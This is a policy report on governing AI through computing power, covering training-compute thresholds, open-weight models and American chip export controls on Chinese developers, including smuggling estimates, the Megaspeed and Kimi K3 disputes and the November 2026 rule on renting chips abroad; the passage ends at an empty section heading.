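# Do Rules on AI Computing Power Hold When Outside Developers and Open-Weight Models Enter?

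## How rules on computing power work, and who can stay outside them

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence through the chips and computing power it needs. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors in purpose-built data centres. Since 2022, governments have regulated those processors and the training runs on them. Some rules limit who may buy or rent the chips, while others impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size or restrict who may use the finished model.

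None of these rules covers everyone. A developer may work in a country where a rule does not apply, or train a model too small to trigger it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run and modify it without asking. The practical question is how much a rule achieves while these people remain outside it.

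### Chips as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through compute. It starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to hold back. Once someone publishes a paper, others can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Only one user can have a chip's capacity at a given moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut that user off.

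Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a size that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they cannot measure a research team's talent this way. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. TSMC of Taiwan held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they could change.

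Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so rules on compute would be of little use to a regulator if compute had little to do with what models can do. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly, along a power law, as they added parameters, data and compute. Developers have increased compute accordingly. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. However, lower prediction error does not translate predictably into skill at a particular task, so the link between compute and capability is looser than the smooth curves suggest.

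The rules also have practical gaps. A satellite image of a data centre reveals little about the work inside, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A government could build a data centre underground, although nobody had demonstrated an underground AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. But rules aimed at AI chips have the advantage of leaving nearly all computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022.

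### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, most of which are floating-point operations, or FLOP. Rules on training runs concern this total, while export rules on chips concern speed, which is measured in the easily confused unit of FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 processor, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

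Outsiders can estimate that total without entering the data centre, provided they know two numbers. For a language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, who counted the operations in a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each token the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. That gives 6N operations per token, and 6ND for the whole text.

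Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient check, because Meta disclosed both numbers. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The team's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Such a run would take about 200,000 chip-weeks on A100s at their rated speed, and real clusters run well below that. The total puts the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in an American executive order that ended in January 2025.

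For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, *N* is the number of active parameters, as explained in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Researchers also differ on whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers; *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two well-known studies that made opposite choices. The European Commission lets providers base their estimates on either hardware use or the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same result as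 the formula.

The dispute over which compute to include is more serious than the one over how to count it. After the main training run, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on further examples and by other means. Heim and Koessler would leave this work out of the total because it usually added around 1 percent to the compute and downstream developers repeat it many times. But they report that such enhancements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act count the enhancements that a developer makes before deployment. Under either approach, enhancements can make a model much more capable while adding very little to its compute total.

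### The four kinds of rule

Controls on chip sales act earliest, before anyone has trained a model. In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted chipmaking equipment. It revised the rules a year later. The duty falls on the seller, and performance limits determine which chips are covered. However, sellers lose track of chips after delivery. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on being able to verify the end user, spot diversion through third countries and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent chips, but provide no means of doing so.

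Know-your-customer checks apply when a customer rents computing power. Most AI developers own few chips and rent remote access to a cloud provider's, so the provider is well placed to establish who the customer is and who owns it. The threshold for these checks can be set high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting compute for a run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million in 2024. Providers already record chip-hours and network configuration for billing. Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

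A compute threshold instead attaches duties to training runs above a given size, without denying anyone chips. Developers must typically notify the authorities, test the model for dangerous capabilities and protect its weights from theft. They know roughly how large a run will be before starting it, so the duties can begin before the model exists. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that crossing one should lead to closer examination, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. The weak point is verifying a run's size. Ansari found in April 2026 that the regimes of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

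Limits on release or use apply once the model is ready. A developer may keep the model closed by holding the weights on its own servers and selling access, either to the general public or only to vetted customers. A government may require permission before a developer publishes weights or sends them abroad. These limits need not mention compute, but they apply to the same models and often the same companies as the other rules, and they cover a stage that those rules do not.

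In most industries, regulation focuses on this last stage, the sale and use of the product. Sastry and colleagues argue that for the gravest risks from AI, such regulation would be inadequate without rules on development. They reason that authorities cannot reliably find every copy of a model, because running one takes little compute and thieves can steal weights that the developer meant to keep private. They add that a single use can have effects far beyond its setting, for instance if a model helps someone design a pathogen and the design then circulates. These reasons support early intervention, but they also imply that authorities can do little once a model is in use.

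### Once the weights are public

Chip controls, cloud checks and compute thresholds all depend on a large training run that is still to come or under way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without such a run. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a person who downloads the weights gets the benefit without repeating them. Denying Meta more chips or imposing a new reporting duty does not delete the downloaded copies, and Meta cannot delete them either. A developer can attach a licence, as Meta did, but contracts and copyright are much weaker barriers than possession of a physical object, especially across borders.

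Running a copy of a model still takes hardware, though far less than training it did. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Small models run on a laptop or a phone. Changing a model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an earlier open-weight model from Meta, with one graphics processor and $200.

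Serving a published model to millions of people takes thousands of chips in data centres that authorities can find, so chip controls and cloud checks can still partly limit mass deployment, even of open-weight models. They don't cover small-scale use, which may be enough for some dangers, such as help with a single cyberattack or a single pathogen. A limit on release can prevent publication, but if it fails once, it can control the copies no better than the other rules can.

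### Who stays outside

An outside developer is one who is not bound by a given rule or does not follow it. The term covers people in very different positions. Users of published weights, who may not develop anything, escape the rules in another way.

A funded developer in another jurisdiction has engineers, capital and perhaps the support of its own government. Domestic reporting duties may have no force there, so chip controls target the developer directly. Sastry and colleagues listed several ways it can respond: smuggling chips, buying chips that fall outside the controls, renting from a cloud provider, or using lower-grade chips in larger numbers. Over a longer period, its government can also fund a supply chain with no foreign involvement. Each of these takes money or time, so the controls may slow such a developer without stopping it.

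A developer inside the jurisdiction but below the compute threshold breaks no law. It may be small, or it may get more capability from each operation, an advantage that spreads to all developers as algorithms improve. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If that pace held, a developer could match the 2024 performance of Llama 3.1 405B with 10^25 operations after about 16 months, or 10 to 25 months across the interval. Kembery notes that progress may also plateau. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one, is another way to gain capability with little compute.

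How much this matters depends on which models are dangerous. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, falling compute requirements will eventually let developers reach that level while staying below any fixed threshold. If the danger comes mainly from the newest and most capable models, a threshold stays useful for longer, because the leading developers benefit from the same efficiency gains and go on to train still larger models. Sastry and colleagues lean towards the second view for as long as scaling keeps improving models, but they also cite AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding system that surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. Lowering the threshold is an imperfect remedy because, as Heim and Koessler note, better efficiency and cheaper chips also bring less wealthy developers within reach of a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

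A user of downloaded weights may have no training run to report and may use too little compute for any cloud provider to notice. Such users could include hobbyists, hospitals, criminal groups and foreign ministries. When a developer abroad publishes its weights, it makes them available to users in every jurisdiction with internet access, including the one that tried to restrict its chips. A small company can then fine-tune those weights and offer something close to the original model while its own compute stays far below the regulatory threshold.

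### Four questions for each case

The legal text only partly determines who is covered. A threshold may bind every leading company in a country and still miss the model that most people there download. Where authorities depend on self-reported figures, some developers may also fail to carry out their duties under the rules.

For open-weight models, the usual measure of delay is the lag between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones, which researchers have estimated in months. Outsiders with less money would trail the leaders even without a rule, so a lag does not by itself show that the rule worked. The rule's effect is the additional delay, and estimating it requires a guess about what would have happened without the rule. The value of that delay depends on how others use the time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that society use its most powerful,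 governable compute to build defences before the same capabilities spread to hardware that nobody can supervise.

Companies that comply at first may later stop, because withholding a model means giving up revenue, and that sacrifice may come to look pointless if a rival releases something similar. Sastry and colleagues mention a related worry that rules on information burden law-abiding and domestic developers while foreign or law-breaking ones carry on undeterred. A legal duty can survive this pressure if the state is willing to enforce it, but a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as management wants it to.

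Rules on computing power have drawbacks. Reporting duties put trade secrets in government files, where spies may look for them. Customer checks reduce privacy, licensing can entrench the largest firms, and a threshold set too low burdens developers of harmless models. Chip controls immediately reduce chip makers' sales. They also give the target country more reason to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, it is no longer subject to the control. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, since a limit can become too loose or too strict as the technology changes.

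## American chip export controls and Chinese developers

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls on AI chips to try to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can obtain. These outside developers have money, engineers and government backing, and they have released a series of strong open-weight models despite the controls. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether the controls have failed or whether Chinese models would be even stronger without them.

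### How the limits moved

The Commerce Department first restricted sales to individual companies. In 2019 it added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. In October 2022 it extended controls to all chips above a certain performance, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

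Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. American rules now express arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800.

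Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could sell in China without a licence. Their links to other chips were slower than those of the A100 and H100, but their arithmetic speed was nearly the same. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. Somala points out in *Ban the H20* that Chinese companies held large stockpiles of both chips by then.

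Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400, half the limit. It is weak for training but good for running finished models. To write each new token, a model must reread its weights and its record of the preceding text from memory, so memory often limits long answers more than arithmetic does. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and reads it faster. Somala reports that it produces up to 20 percent more tokens per second than the H100, and cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. The limit on arithmetic speed therefore still allowed the sale of chips suited to running models, a use that was becoming more important.

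In late 2024, the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States and 18 friendly countries would have unrestricted access to chips, China and other adversaries would have none, and everyone else would buy under conditions. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

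In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which had already imported almost $18 billion worth. The department lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

Later the administration allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and so has a TPP more than three times the 2022 limit. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales did not reach that scale, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced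 chips in the three months to October.

### How much computing power China has

Researchers add up the computing power of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. Using this measure, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that this share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips ended up, and estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States.

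Smuggling probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the true figure is near the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled. Public allegations already add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a figure near the bottom would mean that investigators and journalists have found most of the trade. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with this range, but the three are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the first and Epoch AI borrowed part of its approach.

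Chinese trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian statistics show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Chip smuggling into China grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 on Epoch AI's central estimates, partly because tighter rules made it more profitable. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, the months of the H20 ban. Many were B200s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and are far more powerful than the banned H20s. Reselling such chips is legal inside China, so American investigators have to catch them before they arrive.

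Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In the biggest, the Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. It accuses them of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but specifically places only $510 million worth there, all in April and May 2025. In a smaller case, against Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Most of the other allegations have yet to be tested in court.

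#### The Megaspeed investigation

According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since its founding in 2023. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are newer, faster chips and account for more than a third of the computing power in all publicly alleged cases of diversion. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China.

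The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement reported in Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead. Megaspeed maintains that all its activities are lawful. NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026) reports that Singapore's police looked into suspected false statements about server purchases and found too little evidence of an offence, but that investigations of the company and six people continue.

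Suspicion of Megaspeed did not lead quickly to a penalty. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after opening its inquiry. By then, reports of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had made the case a political scandal. Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

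### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The column opposes tighter controls and does not give a source for these figures.

Counting chips overstates Huawei's computing power, because each of its chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful. If Huawei kept up the rate in the column all year, it would ship about 1.14 million accelerators, equivalent to roughly 140,000 to 230,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. The Hudson Institute also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which puts Huawei at the equivalent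 of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and the United States at 6.89 million. Even 230,000 chips would be little more than 3 percent of the American figure. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since 2024 and Chinese factories make little of. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Huawei is stuck with older manufacturing processes, so Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times to nine times. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

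Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Some large systems nonetheless use Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and has computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but more than enough to train a large model if the hardware runs reliably.

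### DeepSeek and the H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. R1 rivalled the best American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day on the news. Many people concluded that China had caught up, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Much of the excitement was about DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its model for about $6 million.

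The claim was narrower than it sounded. DeepSeek had multiplied the chip-hours of V3's training by a rental price of $2 per hour, leaving out earlier experiments, staff and the work that turned V3 into R1. The compute was small too. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. DeepSeek achieved this partly through a mixture-of-experts design and careful engineering to make up for the H800's slower links. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 is strong evidence that the 2022 rule left a serious gap, but it is much weaker evidence about the later rules that closed that gap.

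By 2026, when V4 came out, DeepSeek was working with Huawei to build systems around Ascend processors, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by the American public broadcaster VOA. V4 belongs to a generation of Chinese models whose training runs were still modest. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is right, V4 took at most about six times as much compute as V3.

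It is still unclear whether Chinese developers can train a leading model entirely on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

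### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, based on the released configuration, that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. The Information called it the largest open-source model in the world. It ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

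Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of breaking American rules. He wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers containing GB300 chips and had gained access to GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3.

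Nvidia disagreed about policy, with Huang arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it. That argument did not address the factual claims about servers and distillation.

Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible. Tom's Hardware describes two of these changes. One is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less compute. The other changes how information moves between layers. Moonshot claims that together they made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. If so, K3 would need about 40 percent of the compute that K2's design would have needed for the same result.

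The released weights and configuration confirm K3's size and unusual architecture, but not which chips Moonshot used. By a rough calculation, the model could fit within the compute estimates for Chinese developers. With 104 billion active parameters, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 32 trillion tokens, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But Moonshot could have done the same run on smuggled chips, rented chips or a mixture.

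The claim about Thailand is consistent with Triolo's comment to VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. But renting such chips abroad was generally permitted at the time, subject to some restrictions on users and uses, and Washington did not move to limit it until November. Buying GB300 servers would be a clearer breach than gaining access to them in Thailand, but Kratsios does not distinguish between the two. He also says only "likely", so it remains uncertain whether either set of chips was used to train K3.

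Both sides of the distillation dispute could be partly right. Anthropic said in September that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Both accusers are competitors with access to their own logs. Their accusations support the view that Moonshot tried to distil American models, but do not show how much K3 gained from it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mostly matters in post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks. A new architecture could have improved the earlier, much larger stage, while American outputs helped with the later one. Arena's chief executive thinks K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models, but a leaderboard position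 cannot show how much the architecture and distillation each contributed.

### Did the controls fail?

People who believe that the controls failed can point to the performance of Chinese models. By late 2026, the best ones were about six months behind the American leaders, according to 80,000 Hours, although the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Scarcity also appears to have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," said Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, quoted by Fortune (2026). She added that this had forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. Any better methods that result will remain useful even if chips become plentiful.

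The same remark supports the opposite reading, because Zhang names chips as the limit on what Moonshot could do. The sizes of training runs also support that reading. If the largest Chinese runs stood at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026, they were only about half the size of the run Meta had completed for an open-weight model by July 2024. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have combined the same methods with much larger runs. In late November, Reuters reported that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, was behind schedule with its next model, and one of its sources said the new limits on rented chips could delay the model further.

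The compute ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, however. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 7,000 of them could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in twelve weeks. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is more than 90 times that number. China therefore had enough chips for much larger runs, but they were spread among many owners who also needed them for experiments and serving customers. The controls may still have kept the runs small indirectly, by making chips scarce enough that these uses competed with training.

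Low revenue is another possible cause. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They might have trained smaller models even if Nvidia could have sold them any chip it made. ChinaTalk also warns that counting operations understates mixture-of-experts models like K3. A smaller compute total need not mean an equally large gap in capability.

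Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what Chinese companies would have done with free access to chips. The $18 billion they spent on H20s shows strong demand, but not how many H100s or GB300s they would have bought, or how much computing power they would have devoted to training. American developers with plenty of chips also look for more efficient methods to save money, so DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably have made some of their discoveries without the controls. It is even harder to say how quickly Huawei would have improved. Perhaps a third of China's computing power was smuggled, so the results of the controls as the United States enforced them are little evidence of what stricter enforcement would do.

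The controls very probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they have not kept those developers from producing models close to the frontier. The length of the delay caused by the controls is unknown, because the observed gap of about six months also reflects differences in money, talent and starting position.

### The argument that controls backfire

Some critics go further and argue that the controls will eventually leave the United States worse off. One of them, writing in Townhall, voted in Congress for a 1998 law that made commercial satellites subject to the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost customers. This critic expects chip controls to have a similar effect because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales then pay for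 better chips, while Nvidia loses revenue that it could have spent on research.

The satellite case is a real warning, but chips are harder to replace because China has to reproduce a highly concentrated supply chain and the United States restricts equipment and memory as well as finished chips. Beijing also restricted imports of the H20 chip when Washington allowed its sale again, which weakens the hope that sales would keep China dependent. Supporters of the backfire argument could answer that Beijing had learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. If so, some of the damage is already done, and looser rules may not undo it.

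*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, projects how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, under looser and stricter controls.

| Policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
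| Strict controls on smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls had no effect on Chinese production, they would widen the American lead in either column. If they were instead the whole reason Chinese production succeeded, the American lead would be five times both under strict controls with success and under looser controls with failure. On Rhodium Group's projections, then, even a very strong backfire effect would cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it. The projections end in 2030, though, and a Chinese chip industry that no longer needed foreign suppliers could keep growing beyond the reach of any American rule. Chan similarly expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, and China's AI industry to become less vulnerable over time.

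### Checking where chips are

Congress has turned its attention to enforcing the existing limits. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that advanced chips sold abroad have not been diverted to countries such as China.

The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits or inventories, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Audits are the simplest method, but Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that the text doesn't require inspectors to come unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before a visit.

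The most demanding method determines a chip's location from signals it exchanges with other computers. In common proposals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this method to show that a chip is in the region and not in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, since otherwise a different machine could answer in its place.

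The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require the smaller specialist cloud companies it supplies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in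 general, although software for willing customers is easier to build than a check that smugglers cannot defeat.

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill along with two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that the last congressional leader whose approval the measures needed agreed to include all three in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have each year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

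Under the March version, the Commerce Department would then have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips exported after that. The hundreds of thousands of chips already in China would stay there. For new chips, location checks could expose diversion much sooner, but officials would still have to act on the findings. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's inventory revealed a shortfall of some 50,000 processors long before the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. Location checks also would not detect a Chinese developer using a chip over the internet while it stayed in a Malaysian data centre.

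## Chips rented abroad and the American rule of November 2026

Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, usually by renting them. American export rules dealt mainly with shipments, and renting does not move the chips, so until November 2026 a Chinese developer could apparently rent Nvidia chips abroad that it could not legally buy. Since 19 November 2026, foreign data centres have needed American permission to rent out large amounts of this computing power to Chinese companies.

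### Why renting looked lawful

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export rules. In October 2023 it began to require a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the National Law Review (2026), the text did not expressly address a chip that stayed in a country such as Malaysia while a Chinese company rented time on it. Earlier BIS advice suggested that such rentals were allowed, reasoning that the export rules did not apply to cloud computing services because the provider does not ship any commodity, software or technology to the user.

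Data-centre companies built facilities to meet this demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular members of the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far above their usual economic rank. Some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China, so the import figures overstate the rental business. But a company that could openly sell computing power to Chinese customers had less reason to risk smuggling chips.

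For developers, renting was a way to use Nvidia's newest products. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, agreed to rent a cluster of B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It reportedly accepted paying about half of the price upfront, when around 15 percent is typical. As late as 6 November 2026, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described such rentals as a loophole that American law did not close. (Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

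### Earlier attempts to close the gap

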